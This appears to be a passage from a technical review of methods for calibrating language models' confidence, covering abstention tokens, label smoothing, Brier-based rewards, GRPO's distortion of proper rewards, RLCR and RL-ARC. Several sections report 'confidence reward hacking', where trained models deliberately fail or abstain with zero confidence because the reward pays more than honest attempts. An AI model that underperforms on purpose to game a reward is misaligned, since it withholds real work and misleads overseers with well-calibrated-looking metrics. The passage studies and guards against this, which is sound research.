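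| Question set and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% |
| Probability threshold | 41.1% | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 52.5% | 24.1% | 23.4% |
| "I don't know" token | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA, original model | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% |
| Probability threshold | 20.6% | 11.3% | 68.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 20.4% | 9.3% | 70.3% |
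| "I don't know" token | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, the trained model avoided more than half of the errors without losing right answers. On PopQA, it avoided nine in ten errors but also lost 42% of the right answers, more than the "small decrease" that Cohen and colleagues describe. Overall, it did at least as well as semantic entropy, which requires sampling several answers.

Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss left accuracy roughly unchanged, so new knowledge does not explain the gains. The effect on other writing was small. On three summarisation tasks, scores for overlap with reference summaries were 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 100 lower than the original model's. But the program ignored the new token while generating these summaries, because a long text would probably have triggered it somewhere.

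The training can fail badly in small models. In the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, the new token's initial probability was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and its gradients very large. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model made no correct predictions. Larger models did not have this problem, but training without the limit on λ and the extra penalty produced a model that put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere.

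The loss also treats the next token in the training text as correct. If the text contains a misconception and the model predicts it, λ is zero and the model doesn't learn to be uncertain about it. Many sentences also have several valid continuations, and the loss counts a reasonable alternative as an error. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the loss to tokens such as names, where a wrong prediction more often means a wrong fact.

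Antunes and colleagues instead give their decision model a "none of these" option and train it on questions where none of the listed options applies. After training, they adjust the option's log-odds for how often such questions occur in use. For example, the model might give this option a probability of 30%. If such questions made up 20% of the calibration data but make up only 5% of those in use, the adjusted probability is about 8%. An operator who knows the real rate can make this correction without retraining.

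### Ordinary fine-tuning and label smoothing

Token probabilities also change when nobody is trying to train them. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics and tracked twelve confidence measures based on token probabilities or on agreement between outputs. The paper scored each measure on how well it rejects poor answers, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one. Across the 216 combinations of model, task and measure, fine-tuning lowered the score in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and raised it in 104 (47 significant).

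Part of this change may come from the starting point, since a model that has not yet learned a task may not produce suitable outputs. Between the first and last epochs of training, the score still fell in 110 cases, but only two of those drops were significant. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of Qwen2.5-14B's average token probability from 0.687 to 0.553 but raised Gemma-2-9B's from 0.399 to 0.517. Systems that rely on token probabilities therefore need retesting after every round of fine-tuning.

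The study also found that average token probabilities tended to rise over the epochs whether or not the outputs improved. The ordinary loss encourages this, because its target puts 100% on the reference token. Label smoothing softens the target. With *K* possible tokens, it becomes

(1 − ε) + ε/*K* for the reference token, and ε/*K* for every other token

For a three-option question with ε = 0.1, the target is 0.933 for the reference option and 0.033 for each of the others. Subtracting an entropy term βH(*p*) from the loss has a similar effect. The entropy H(*p*) = −Σ *p* log *p* is larger for flatter distributions, and β sets the strength of the term.

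Both regularisers apply the same pressure to easy and hard questions. They can correct general overconfidence, but their targets contain no information about which answers are doubtful. Such information mattered in an ablation by Cohen and colleagues, who replaced their λ, which depends on the model's error at each token, with a fixed value. The model then declined more questions it could have answered, but was not much better at declining the ones it would have got wrong.

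Smoothing every token can also damage written answers. A model that matched the targets exactly at ε = 0.1 would draw a token at random from the whole vocabulary a tenth of the time. A sampled answer of 20 tokens would have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of containing no such draw. Smoothing only the option letters or always picking the most probable token avoids this problem.

### Why a 1-or-0 reward sharpens the distribution

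Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness has a stronger tendency towards overconfidence than fine-tuning on reference answers does. Suppose a model picks option *a* with probability *p*ₐ, and that option is right with probability ηₐ, given everything the model can tell about the question. Under the usual RLVR reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is

*J* = Σ *p*ₐηₐ

This is a weighted average of the chances ηₐ, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest ηₐ. If the three options are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that picks them in those proportions scores 0.46 on average, while a model that always picks the first scores 0.60.

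The gradient shows that training immediately moves the model away from a calibrated distribution. If *f*ₐ is the raw score that the model converts into *p*ₐ, the derivative of *J* with respect to *f*ₐ is *p*ₐ(ηₐ − *J*). For the calibrated model, the derivatives are +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036, so the first option gains probability and the other two lose it. The expected reward keeps rising until the first option has all the probability, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

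An entropy bonus stops the distribution from collapsing completely. Maximising *J* + βH(*p*) gives probabilities proportional to exp(ηₐ/β). With β = 0.3, the three options get 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12, which is close to their true probabilities. But if one option had a 60% chance and 99 others shared the remaining 40%, the same β would give the first option only 7%. The resulting probabilities therefore also depend on β and on the number of alternatives.

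### A reward that follows the Brier score

A small change to the reward makes the calibrated distribution the target. The reward becomes *c*ₐ − *p*ₐ, where *c*ₐ is 1 if the sampled option is right and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₐ is the probability the model gave that option. If the model gave an option a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.2 if the option is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. Antunes and colleagues credit the method to eve-rlcd, an open-source project by Anthony Maio, and give a short proof.

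The standard policy gradient multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log probability of the sampled option. Averaged over samples, this is

Σ *p*ₐ(*c*ₐ − *p*ₐ)∇log *p*ₐ = Σ (*c*ₐ − *p*ₐ)∇*p*ₐ = −½∇Σ (*p*ₐ − *c*ₐ)²

The first step uses *p*ₐ∇log *p*ₐ = ∇*p*ₐ, and the second is the chain rule. The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so the average update is gradient descent on the Brier score with the gradient halved. Because the Brier score is proper, it is lowest on average when every *p*ₐ equals ηₐ.

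Suppose the three options are again right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the model is overconfident and gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The two rewards change the raw scores in these directions:

| Option | Chance of being right | Model's probability | Change under 1-or-0 reward | Change under *c* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.064 | −0.048 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.022 | +0.034 |
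| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.042 | +0.014 |

The 1-or-0 reward makes the model even more confident in A, while the corrected reward moves probability to B and C. C's probability rises at first, although it is already right, because lowering A's score raises the probabilities of the other options. Once the probabilities of A, B and C reach 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average change is zero for every option.

The derivation requires the program to treat *p*ₐ in the reward as a fixed number. If the gradient also passed through the reward, training would maximise Σ *p*ₐ(ηₐ − *p*ₐ). In this example, that sum is largest at probabilities of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, which form an underconfident distribution. The identity also assumes separate options. For written answers, *p*ₐ is the probability of one wording, so there is again the problem that one meaning can have several wordings.

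Sampling is necessary only when the outcome reveals nothing about the other options. For example, if an office sends a letter to one department, it learns whether that department was right, but not which other department would have been. When the right option is known, training can apply the Brier score directly and avoid the noise from sampling. Antunes and colleagues do this and add cross-entropy to the Brier score.

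### How GRPO can undo a proper reward

Even with a proper reward, a model can end up miscalibrated if the training algorithm distorts that reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict uncertain yes/no outcomes by giving a probability *q* of yes. The reward, also a proper scoring rule, is log *q* if the outcome is yes and log(1 − *q*) if it is no.

The problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose the true chance is 80% and a group contains two predictions, 0.8 and 0.9. If the outcome is yes, the reward for 0.9 is 0.12 higher than for 0.8. If the outcome is no, it is 0.69 lower. On average, the reward for 0.9 is lower by 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.04, so it correctly favors 0.8.

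Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. In a group of two, the better prediction always scores +1 and the worse one −1. The prediction of 0.9 therefore scores +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, an average of +0.6, so training favours it. A Brier reward would fail in the same way here, because the division preserves only the order of the two rewards.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own chance of a yes. GRPO drove the predictions to 1%, the lowest available value, when the true chance was below one half, and to 99%, the highest, when it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments to predict whether switching off one gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The comparison also included PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward,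 and RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group.

| Algorithm | Simulation ECE | Gene data ECE | Gene data AUROC | Gene data accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Removing the division fixed the calibration without reducing accuracy. Subtracting the group's mean is harmless, since it only scales the expected gradient by (*G* − 1)/*G* for a group of *G* answers. Qwen3-4B wrote its probability as a percentage, so the finding also matters for rewards on a stated number. These experiments did not test questions with one fixed answer, so the size of the effect there is less clear.

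### Several answers with probabilities

The output distribution can also become text. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. A user can then see the alternatives without access to token probabilities, and each confidence belongs to an answer, whatever its wording. For *K* answers with confidences *q*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

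*R* = Σ *c*ᵢ − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

One response in the paper gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. If only tuberculosis were right, the reward would be 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82.

The comparison model was trained with the same kind of reward but wrote a single answer. The test sets covered programming, trivia questions with some of the supporting text removed, and medical diagnosis, where several answers can be right.

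| Task | Accuracy of top answer, single | Accuracy of top answer, three | ECE of top answer, single | ECE of top answer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Trivia | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

In diagnosis, the three-answer model covered more of the correct conditions than three separate samples from the single-answer model, and it used about 60% fewer tokens. But its top answer was right less often, which matters if the user acts on only one answer. In programming, it improved on both measures, though its ECE of 0.37 is still poor.

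The trivia result shows that a proper reward can fail for lack of exploration. The right answer was among the three answers less than 30% of the time, so the confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%. The model started with a strong tendency to make them add up to exactly 100%, which training did not remove.

Puri and colleagues also compared the variety of answers from models trained only on correctness. Among 30 diagnoses per case, the single-answer model gave about four different ones and the three-answer model gave about eight. This fits the prediction that a 1-or-0 reward concentrates probability on one answer, although part of the difference comes from requiring the three answers in a response to differ.

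## Reinforcement learning rewards for stated confidence

The RLVR reward ignores stated confidence. The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty when that confidence is far from the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with the Brier score and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

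*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

For the City of Culture question, a model that answers Glasgow with 85% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.0225, or about 0.98. If it answers York, it gets −0.72 at 85% confidence and −0.04 at 20% confidence.

### Why honest confidence pays best

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting this from *p*, the expected reward for correctness, gives

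*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model therefore gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating its honest confidence, *q* = *p*. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If Glasgow has a 70% chance of being right and York 20%, answering with honest confidence gives an average reward of 0.49 for Glasgow and 0.04 for York.

A training run may not reach this optimum, as Xi and colleagues found with a similar reward.

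### Results in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one, and a third included neither, so the appropriate confidence varied between questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, because that division can undo the effect of a proper reward.

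Damani and colleagues mainly compared their model with the same base model trained by RLVR. They tried several ways of getting a confidence from the RLVR model, including training a second 7-billion-parameter model to classify its solutions as right or wrong. The last three columns of the table show averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets accuracy | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
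|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, final-layer probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

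On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly removed the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. It was less successful at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence, and an isotonic map would correct most of that probability's calibration error on these questions. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for stating 62.1% confidence in every answer. Much of the improvement on HotpotQA therefore comes from a better overall level of confidence.

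The results on the other sets are stronger evidence for RLCR, because its AUROC of 0.68 was well above the 0.60 of the next best measure. A map fitted to HotpotQA answers could not have produced that ranking. But an ECE of 0.21 is still high, and it is an average over sets with very different results. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model looked well calibrated only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything and every method got about 90% of the questions right.

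Results for two other models were similar but uneven. For OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.23 and 0.36, so most of the miscalibration remained. On the other datasets, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.71 with RLCR and 0.62 with RLVR, and an ECE of 0.17 and 0.29. RLCR's accuracy was within about 1.5 points of RLVR's in all four comparisons.

RLCR also produced a lower ECE than RLVR when both were trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers (0.10 against 0.26), with accuracy at about 73% for both. The second model ranked the mathematics answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched it after brief supervised fine-tuning on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The fine-tuned version scored only 43.8% on non-mathematical questions, against 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often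 found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The written analysis of uncertainty accounts for a small part of the gain. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip it, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and the responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the RLVR model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Small classifiers predicted correctness better from responses that included the analyses, so the analyses contain usable information. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without them, presumably because it could find the same weaknesses in the solution itself.

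RLCR also made the model's confidences in competing answers more consistent. On HotpotQA, its confidences in different answers to the same question usually added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they added up to more than 100%, but by less than with RLVR. Weighting each sampled answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

### When a wrong answer pays better

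A project that cares a lot about calibration might double the penalty. The best confidence for any given answer is still *p*, because multiplying a proper score by 2 does not move its optimum. With a penalty weight of *k*, however, the expected reward at honest confidence is

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*)

An honest attempt has an expected reward of *p*² when *k* = 1 and *p*(2*p* − 1) when *k* = 2. The second is negative whenever *p* is below one half; at *p* = 0.3, it is −0.12. An answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", receives exactly 0 if the model states 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. In these cases, the model therefore gets more reward for failing on purpose than for an honest attempt.

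Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table compares five rewards, using natural logarithms. The middle columns give the expected reward for an honest attempt, while deliberate failure earns a reward of 0.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 | Failure pays better |
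|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | never |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² | −2*q*² | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | below 50% |
| Correctness plus log score | 1 + log *q* | log(1 − *q*) | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | below 65% |
| Brier score alone | −(1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | below 100% |
| Log score alone | log *q* | log(1 − *q*) | −0.61 | −0.67 | −0.33 | below 100% |

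Damani and colleagues had already proved that a fixed bonus for correctness makes a proper score safe if the bonus is large enough and the score is bounded. Tan and colleagues give conditions for any pair of smooth functions, where *f*(*q*) is the reward for a right answer and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one:

1. At every confidence, *f*′(*q*)/(*q* − 1) and *g*′(*q*)/*q* have the same value, *h*(*q*).
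2. *h*(*q*) is never positive.
3. As *q* approaches zero, *f*(*q*) is at least as large as *g*(*q*).

Conditions 1 and 2 make honesty optimal. The expected reward is *pf*(*q*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*q*), and under condition 1 its slope is (*q* − *p*)*h*(*q*). If *h* is negative, the expected reward rises until *q* reaches *p* and falls afterwards. If *h* is zero everywhere, as with the RLVR reward, every stated confidence earns the same expected reward. Tan and colleagues call such a reward weakly safe because it gives the model no incentive to fail, but also no incentive to be calibrated.

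Condition 3 ensures that the model earns more reward by improving its answers. When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward changes with its probability *p* of being right at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at the same confidence. A better answer therefore raises the expected reward as long as this difference is positive. Conditions 1 and 2 imply that *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence grows, so the difference is smallest at zero confidence and only needs to be checked there.

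If the expected reward fell anywhere as *p* rose, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, a model could earn more reward by making itself less accurate. For example, a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly could lower that chance to 10% by writing nonsense in two thirds of its responses, and state 10% as its confidence.

With a Brier penalty of weight *k*, the gap at zero confidence is 1 − *k*, so the weight can be at most 1. RLCR uses this maximum safe weight. With a log score, no weight is safe for all confidences, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. In practice, a small weight and a minimum confidence solve this. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/log 202 (about 0.19) and a minimum confidence of 1/202. With these values, a model always gets more reward by trying to answer correctly and reporting its confidence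 honestly.

### How often models learn to fail

Damani and colleagues tested for the exploit with a task designed to encourage it. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or abstain by answering −1 with zero confidence. When trained with correctness plus the log score, it answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero. With RLCR, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log version did not collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR.

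Tan and colleagues then found the exploit on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and two versions of HotpotQA. HotpotQA-Modified removes two source paragraphs at random from each training and test question, which makes some questions much harder. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
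|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Same, log weight 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

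On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy by about 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, relative to training on correctness alone. This matches the expected rewards, because more of the hard questions have a less than 50% chance of being answered correctly. The log version, under which failing earns a higher expected reward when that chance is below 65%, lowered accuracy more at every difficulty level.

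The other sets fit the prediction less well. The doubled penalty had little effect on BigMath, even though the model got only about a third of the hard problems right. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero on problems of every difficulty. Qwen3-4B did not use the exploit on DeepMath at all. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, failed selectively on HotpotQA-Modified under the doubled penalty, but not under the log version, which rewards failure even more. The formulas show when a reward allows the exploit, but not whether a model will learn it in a particular run.

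Models usually failed by declining to answer, which the grader counts as wrong. After training with the doubled penalty, Qwen3-4B abstained on 3% of easy questions, 32% of medium ones and 53% of hard ones in HotpotQA-Modified. After training on correctness alone, the rates were 0.2%, 2% and 6%.

Tan and colleagues point out that selective failure is easy to miss because overall accuracy can rise during training. A project that trains confidence this way should track accuracy and abstention separately on hard questions, and compare both with a run trained only on correctness. Good calibration doesn't rule out selective failure, since a model that always fails with zero confidence has a perfect ECE and Brier score.

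### Rewards for confidence alone

Two earlier methods, SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt, reward only the confidence. As Tan and colleagues describe them, SaySelf first fine-tunes the model on sampled-accuracy labels and then applies a reward based on the Brier score, while Rewarding Doubt uses a log score with limits on the confidence. Both aim to calibrate the model's confidence in answers it can already give, without trying to improve those answers.

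Damani and colleagues adapted this approach to a reasoning model by training their RLVR model further with a Brier reward and no reward for correctness. When they applied the loss to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero and the model wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. They then applied the loss only to the analysis and confidence tokens, a method they credit to Rewarding Doubt. The reward could no longer directly favour worse answers, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

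The adapted version of SaySelf had a good ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR on the same questions. Its Brier score of 0.24 was about what the model would get by stating its average accuracy every time. One possible reason is that the RLVR model it started from put almost all its confidences between 90% and 100%, leaving little variation for the reward to reinforce. SaySelf's supervised stage should help with this, but the adapted version left it out, so the comparison does not test SaySelf as published.

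### Rewards based on abstention thresholds

Another family of rewards starts from the decision to answer or abstain. Kalai and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, propose scoring models like candidates in a quiz with a stated threshold *t*. In the account that Tan and colleagues give, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. An attempt with probability *p* of being right has the expected reward

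*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. The model should therefore answer when its chance exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

A reward with a single threshold teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which gives the same incentives as a threshold of 50%. When they later told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61 and its ECE was 0.31.

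Averaging over all thresholds produces a reward for graded confidence. The model states *q*, and the program scores it as if it had answered at every threshold below *q* and abstained at every threshold above. If *w*(*t*) is the weight of threshold *t*, the rewards are

*f*(*q*) = ∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*) d*t* for a right answer

*g*(*q*) = −∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* for a wrong answer

With *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), the integrals are the RLCR rewards, 2*q* − *q*² = 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. RLCR thus has the same expected reward as a quiz with a random threshold, where low thresholds are more likely and the average is one third. Weighting all thresholds equally gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. They prove that all weakly safe rewards have this integral form, apart from constants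 added to *f* and *g*, where the constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

All of these safe rewards favour honest confidence, but they differ in how much they penalise overstatement and understatement. Under RLCR, a confidence that misses *p* by 20 points in either direction lowers the reward by 0.04 on average. The Brier-log hybrid puts more weight on high thresholds, so it penalises overstatement more than understatement. Tan and colleagues constructed two families of rewards to cover the range, Overconfidence-*k* and Underconfidence-*k*, where a larger *k* tilts the reward further in the named direction.

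The next table shows what this means for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. It also gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at a question the model has only a 10% chance of getting right, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training on DeepMath.

| Reward | Cost of stating 70% | Cost of stating 30% | Honest attempt at a 10% chance | DeepMath accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 41.9% |
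| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.062 | 42.0% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 41.7% |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 39.8% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 39.1% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 29.2% |

The trained models mostly followed this order. Those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence shrank as the reward moved towards the other end of the order. ECE and the Brier score improved up to about Overconfidence-4 and then levelled off. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

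Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on BigMath and both HotpotQA sets. It sometimes fell on DeepMath, where the hybrid lost 13 to 20 points, depending on difficulty, and Underconfidence-4 lost about 3. So a reward that never favours deliberate failure can still train a less accurate model.

Part of the reason may be that these rewards give the model little more for attempting a hard question than for abstaining. If the model has a 10% chance of being right and states that as its confidence, an attempt earns an average of 0.1 under correctness-only training, but only 0.01 under RLCR and 0.005 under the hybrid. Abstaining with zero confidence earns 0 under all three. Qwen3-4B's abstentions fit this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 27% of the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified. Correctness-only training reduced this to 6%, while RLCR left it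 at 25%. Accuracy on these questions was 21.3% after correctness-only training and 18.9% after RLCR.

Tan and colleagues offer another explanation, that a heavy penalty for overconfidence slows learning. The penalty favours responses with low confidence, which are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. Their DeepMath runs with Qwen2.5-3B lasted 500 steps, and the hybrid might have caught up with more training. Even with a safe reward, training the answer and the confidence on the same weights may create conflicting gradients, the problem that DCPO tries to avoid.

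Some failures were unrelated to the shape of the reward. In several runs, Qwen2.5-3B stated a confidence of 10 out of 100 for hundreds of steps while writing in its analysis that the answer came straight from the source. It had probably treated the scale as 0 to 10, and the reward then reinforced low numbers because the model was still often wrong. Repeating the runs mostly removed the problem. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B improved on BigMath at first, then collapsed under every reward that Tan and colleagues tried with them.

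Another limit of all these rewards is that they teach the model to estimate the chance that the grader will accept its answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is true. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact string match, so low confidence there may partly reflect doubt about the wording.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

RL-ARC, which Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, introduced, keeps the RLCR reward and adds a second stated number. After solving a problem, the model gives its confidence *r* that the reasoning is correct and its confidence *a* that the answer is correct. The reward is

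*R* = *c* − (*a* − *c*)² − 0.4(*a* − *r*)² for a right answer

*R* = *c* − (*a* − *c*)² − 0.15*r*² for a wrong answer

The reward penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning behind it when the answer is wrong. It does not measure the quality of the reasoning, because *c* depends only on the final answer.

The extra terms slightly change which confidence is optimal. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at *a* = 47% and *r* = 34%. With an 80% chance, the best values are 78% and 71%. The reward for the answer's confidence is therefore no longer exactly proper and favours values up to 3 points too low. A better answer still always gets a higher reward, so RL-ARC does not reward deliberate failure.

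Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics problems and compared RL-ARC with RLVR, RLCR and Behavioral Calibration, a method by Wu and colleagues that bases its reward on abstention thresholds. The first three result columns show averages over six sets of mathematics problems, and the last three show averages over six sets of trivia and reasoning questions.

| Model and method | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
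|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR | 56.9% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Behavioral Calibration | 54.8% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 47.0% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Behavioral Calibration | 66.0% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
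| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in all four comparisons, and its accuracy was at least as high. Its gains in ranking were smaller, except for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The mathematics averages are also noisy because half their weight comes from three competition sets with only 100 problems in total.

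Of the two extra terms, the improvement in ECE comes from the penalty on wrong answers, which directly pushes confidence down after errors. With only that penalty, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.53 on the non-mathematical sets, compared with 0.21 and 0.55 with only the penalty on right answers.

To separate the level of confidence from its link to particular answers, Lee and Lee ran a control experiment in which they took the confidences that Qwen2.5-7B stated after RL-ARC training and shuffled them at random among its answers. On the non-mathematical sets, ECE was 0.19 with shuffled confidences and 0.16 with the real ones, compared with 0.50 after RLVR. About nine tenths of the improvement over RLVR therefore remained after shuffling. On these unfamiliar questions, the reward mostly trained the model to state lower confidence overall, and its AUROC of 0.54 is only a little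 above chance.

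## Keeping accuracy while training confidence

Training a model to state its confidence often changes its accuracy, and the remedy depends on the cause. The model may be able to earn a higher reward by failing deliberately than by making an honest attempt, which is called confidence reward hacking. The accuracy and confidence objectives can require conflicting changes to the same weights. Supervised fine-tuning on texts that include the model's own wrong answers can make those answers more likely. Training can also change the output format, which affects how many answers the grader can parse and sometimes how well the model answers.

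### Wrong answers and output formats

In Cacioli's two training runs on Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6% without wrong answers in the training set and to 49.7% with them. Because the drops were nearly equal, something common to both runs probably caused them, such as three epochs of training on short answers. Wrong answers can still do harm in other setups, since adding more of them lowered the accuracy of Hager and colleagues' smaller model by 8 points.

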